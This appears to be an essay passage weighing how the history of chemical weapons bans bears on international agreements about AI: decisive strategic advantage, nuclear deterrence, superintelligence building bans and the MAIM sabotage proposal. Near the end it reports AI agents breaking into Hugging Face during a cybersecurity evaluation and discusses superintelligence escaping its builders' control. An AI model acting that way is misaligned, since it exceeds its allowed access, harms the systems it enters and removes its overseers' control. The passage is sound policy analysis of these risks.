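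The allegations from Ukraine and Sudan fit the first step of this prediction. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Arias expressed great concern at the growing number of allegations around the world. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also cites assassinations, including the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport.

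Allegations are a poor measure of use, though, since both sides in a war have reasons to make them. CSIS also expected other rulers to imitate Assad because he had recovered most of his territory and rejoined the Arab League. He has since lost power, which makes him a less attractive model, even if chemical weapons had little to do with his fall. It is also unclear how much the weapons helped him. CSIS thinks his attacks showed the weapons to be militarily effective, whereas the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls them largely ineffective. The two may be judging different things, because CSIS considers the terror that gas spreads as well as the casualties.

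The opposing view is that the ban still constrains the governments that break it. O'Brien sees signs of this in the secrecy and small scale of their violations. In Morocco in the 1920s, for example, Spain's army called gas shipments "X Bombs" and hospitals recorded mustard gas burns as typhoid. Such caution can reduce military efficiency. Before the Ghouta attack, Assad's forces apparently failed to warn even their ally Hizballah, whose fighters were exposed to the sarin, though this may have been carelessness rather than secrecy. Horschig and Tezcür report that Price, too, is optimistic about the norm after Syria, but they disagree with him.

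Assad's preference for chlorine supports O'Brien's argument, because it suggests that he avoided the weapon most likely to provoke an attack on his forces. This is less comforting for the victims, since a government can still carry out hundreds of small attacks.

The ban would be much weaker if governments began to defend the use of gas openly, or if armies went back to making and stockpiling it as ordinary equipment. Neither has happened on a visible scale. Russia, Sudan and Assad's Syria all denied the accusations against them, and the evidence from Ukraine and Sudan mostly concerns chemicals with common civilian uses. So far the ban seems to be eroding where the stigma is weakest and use is hardest to prove.

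### Why the threat of 2013 worked

The threat against Syria in 2013 achieved more than any other response since 1997. Obama's earlier warning had not prevented the Ghouta attack, but after it Assad had good reason to expect American missiles. Washington then asked him to give up his chemical weapons, which he could do without losing power, and inspectors could check much of what he handed over. Russia, his main protector, also pressed him to agree. When Russia later stopped cooperating, investigations slowed and the Security Council could no longer act.

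CSIS's experts thought outside governments would find it easier to punish armed groups than states with powerful friends. They expect states to find such protection more easily as rivalry between the great powers grows. The League in 1936 and the UN in the 1980s had a related problem, because their leading members wanted to stay on good terms with the attacker.

Outside powers, like victims, have to consider how a violator could retaliate. Western governments used force only against Syria, which could do little to hurt them in return. They answered Russia, a nuclear power, with expulsions and sanctions. Third-party enforcement can therefore protect a weak country from a state like Syria, but it offers much less protection against an attacker as strong as the countries that would have to punish it.

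## What a decisive lead in AI would change

A country with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) would be even harder to punish than Russia, because its rivals could neither match its advantage nor stop it from getting its way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this idea in 2014 as "decisive strategic advantage". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination", and notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction.

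Such a lead might come from AI that does its own research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence as AI far beyond that. If each generation of AI helped to build a better one, a country a few months ahead might soon be far ahead of all the others. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion and disagree about whether it will happen.

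Someone who knew the history of gas might then argue as follows:

1. States have broken weapons bans when the victim could not reply.
2. A decisive lead in AI would leave every rival unable to reply.
3. Agreements on AI would therefore not bind the leader.

The writers on AI cited below defend parts of this argument, but none bases it on Ethiopia, China or Iraq. Applying those cases to AI is an inference.

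### What counts as a reply

The first premise is true, but at most it supports the prediction that a country with a decisive lead would be more likely to break its agreements. It does not show that a strong state always breaks a ban when it can do so safely. The United States, for example, did not use gas on Japan in 1945, when Japan could barely have retaliated.

The meaning of "reply" also changes between the premises. Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind, and it had few other ways to hurt Italy. A country that fell far behind in AI might be equally unable to answer with AI, yet still be able to retaliate with hundreds of nuclear warheads. For a nuclear-armed rival, the second premise is true only if a lead in AI would also make the rival's nuclear weapons useless.

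### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker side

The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how this might happen by the mid-2030s. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once and intercept any missiles that survive. Pimpale thinks cost has been a bigger obstacle to this than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the nuclear power can always build missiles more cheaply than the attacker can stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the attacker would have the advantage.

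The political scientist James Fearon takes the opposite view in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that a weaker state would have many ways to preserve its nuclear threat, since nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. He adds that the attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, even though an enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt.

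The policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could lose its cities. Winter-Levy also points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares enough about.

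These arguments depend on the weaker side having time to respond. Lalwani says that very fast progress in AI could change the answer. Nuclear forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on the attacker's confidence. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if victory would bring a gain of at least:

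(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage that retaliation would do and I is the cost of attacking. If I is zero and the strike has a one-in-ten chance of success, the gain must be nine times the damage. With a nine-in-ten chance, a gain of one-ninth of the damage is enough. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which the loser has no second strike. But its model assumes that the winner dominates completely, an assumption Fearon disputes.

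Fearon's case seems stronger as long as progress is slow enough for rivals to adapt, because even a small chance of losing several cities should deter most governments. Countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally are in a much worse position, because a rival could gain a decisive lead over them without having to defeat a nuclear arsenal. The comparison with Ethiopia fits these countries best. An ally might threaten to retaliate for them, but Roosevelt's threat on China's behalf had little effect while Japan had reason to doubt it.

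### How large the lead is now

No country appears close to a decisive lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes a closer contest. Business Today (2026) reports its findings that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed" and that they have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) adds that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. The two organisations disagree about whether China has ever been level, probably because they measure performance differently, but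 neither describes a lead that China could not overcome.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 ranked third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind two American models.

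These measurements cover only released models, so a company could be further ahead with models it hasn't released. A lead of a few months would also matter more during an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could then have far better AI than a rival whose systems were still at roughly human level. But a country that is behind may be able to steal the leader's models. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this could prevent a decisive lead, although China might lack the computing power to make full use of what it stole.

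### Promises about how to use a lead

Governments could agree not to use superior AI to overthrow or subjugate one another. Such an agreement would resemble the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas but let states own it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has become vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the leaders who made the promise may be replaced, or may change their minds once domination is within reach.

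In the worked example, a government breaks a ban when its gain (*g*) is larger than the expected harm from retaliation plus other penalties (*a*). For a country with a decisive lead, the expected harm from retaliation is close to zero, as it was for Italy in Ethiopia. But Italy still depended on foreign oil, and Mussolini suspended gas attacks before the League met. A country with a decisive lead would have little reason to fear even an embargo, so most of *a* would disappear too, leaving only penalties at home. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States benefited, and the surveys about a nuclear strike on Iran support that doubt.

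The leader might still keep its promise if it had little to gain by breaking it. Delaney points out that subduing China could be expensive even for a country certain to succeed, because that country would divert resources from economic growth and lose trade. The United States did not conquer the world during its nuclear monopoly, though its few bombs and the Soviet army gave it practical reasons not to try. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people's reluctance to stake everything on a gamble helps prevent such attempts, and that many restraints of this kind would not apply to an artificial system.

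Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", their term for steps taken in advance to make domination difficult or impossible. Developers could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Delaney suggests that the model might also have to block attempts to build a successor without that rule, but doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

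The promise can be useful without being perfectly believable. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, or how long it would last. Patell and Guest think modest reassurance might then be enough to avert a preventive war. Such reassurance would reduce the danger before anyone had a decisive lead, but it would not protect the rival afterwards if the leader changed its mind.

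### Bans on building superintelligence

A ban on building superintelligence would work differently, because no country would gain a decisive lead while everyone complied. A country that broke the ban would remain vulnerable to its rivals until it pulled ahead, and they might be able to stop the project before then.

The worked example can include both facts. The following extension is illustrative, and none of the AI writers cited here makes it. Let n be the number of periods in which rivals can still hurt the violator, and s the chance that they stop the project completely. The violator does better by keeping the ban when:

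(1 − s)·g ≤ p·c·(d + d² + … + dⁿ) + a

The table uses the earlier values of c = 4 and d = 0.8. It assumes that a is zero and that a reply is certain whenever one is possible.

| Agreement | g | s | n | Expected gain | Cost of replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas ban between equals | 10 | 0 | No limit | 10 | 16 | Kept |
| Ban on using a decisive lead | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Broken |
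| Building ban, project cannot be stopped | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 5.8 | Broken |
| Building ban, even chance of stopping it | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 5.8 | Kept |
| The same with a larger prize | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 5.8 | Broken |

With the larger prize, rivals would need about a 94 per cent chance of stopping the project. World domination would be a very large prize, so a building ban depends more on finding projects early and stopping them than on punishing violators. If rivals noticed nothing until the violator had pulled ahead, both n and s would be zero, and the building ban would be no stronger than a promise about use.

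The policy researcher Miles Brundage, also writing for Perry World House, points out as a warning that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possession of germ weapons. He still thinks that norms against these weapons slowed their spread to smaller states and armed groups.

Timing also affects whether governments would agree to a building ban. Pimpale argues that a leading country has no reason to join a treaty that helps only the one behind. Governments renounced gas in 1899, before any of them had it. The small gap between American and Chinese models may therefore make agreement easier now than after one country has moved well ahead, though each may still hope to win.

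### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might try to prevent superintelligence without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to produce a decisive lead. The powers would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort.

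Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of AI deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that it differs from nuclear deterrence, because the rival acts before it is attacked. This matters for the comparison with gas, since China could threaten to sabotage an American project without having superintelligence of its own.

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and gives a personal estimate for each, assuming that the earlier steps hold:

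- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are judgements rather than measurements, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step it requires is fairly likely.

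*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the proposal's threshold for an attack is unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can deter, as they do with cyberattacks on power grids. They also suggest a fairly specific threshold, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help.

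Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a harder problem. A government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the extended inequality, this means c and a are both near zero. Even a high chance of being stopped would then not deter the attempt, unless the wasted money mattered. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still slow the project, and that a government that ignores repeated warnings invites harsher measures.

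The system could also become more dangerous over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the system would be stable only if each side could monitor and sabotage the other's work well enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if governments protected their projects against spies and hackers, only the threat of missile attacks would be left. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so carrying out that threat could start the war it was meant to prevent.

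Other RAND researchers suggest less aggressive ways to keep the peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to withstand a rival's advances, regardless of who is first. This strategy is closer to buying gas masks than to threatening retaliation, and it would reduce what the leader could gain.

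### Where the comparison with gas fails

Governments could give up gas at little economic cost. Advanced AI might speed up medicine, industry and science, so a ban on building it would mean giving up benefits that have nothing to do with war. These benefits make g much larger and give companies and voters a reason to oppose the ban. Chlorine is a partial parallel. Its ordinary uses made the ban on chemical weapons harder to enforce in Syria, but nobody had to give up chlorine itself.

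A breach of an AI ban may also be hard to detect. Soldiers usually know when they have been gassed, and Morrow thinks the victim can be fairly sure who gave the order. Brundage notes that outsiders can observe large computing centres but cannot easily tell what they are used for, or sometimes who controls them. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and a ban that relied on counting chips would then fail.

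Private companies, not armies, build the most capable AI systems, so a government might break an agreement without intending to, or be blamed for work it did not control. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A superintelligent system might not obey the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Such a system might pursue aims of its own, a danger that gas did not pose even though it could drift back over the soldiers who released it. If a violator lost control of its system, there might be no victorious state to punish, and Brundage warns that AI systems may not be deterred as people are.

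The danger of losing control of an AI could make a ban on building it easier to keep than a ban on gas, because each government would have a selfish reason to comply even if its rivals could not retaliate. By one account, Badoglio refused germ weapons for a similar reason, worrying that nobody could predict the consequences. But leaders would have to believe in the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat by a rival.

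There is no settled taboo against AI like the one against gas. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", though they expect attitudes to change. Many leading experts have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but governments do not yet treat that warning as a binding rule. The gas taboo grew partly out of the experience of a world war, after the first ban had failed. If the first country to break a ban on superintelligence gained a decisive lead, its rivals might have no chance to restore the ban.
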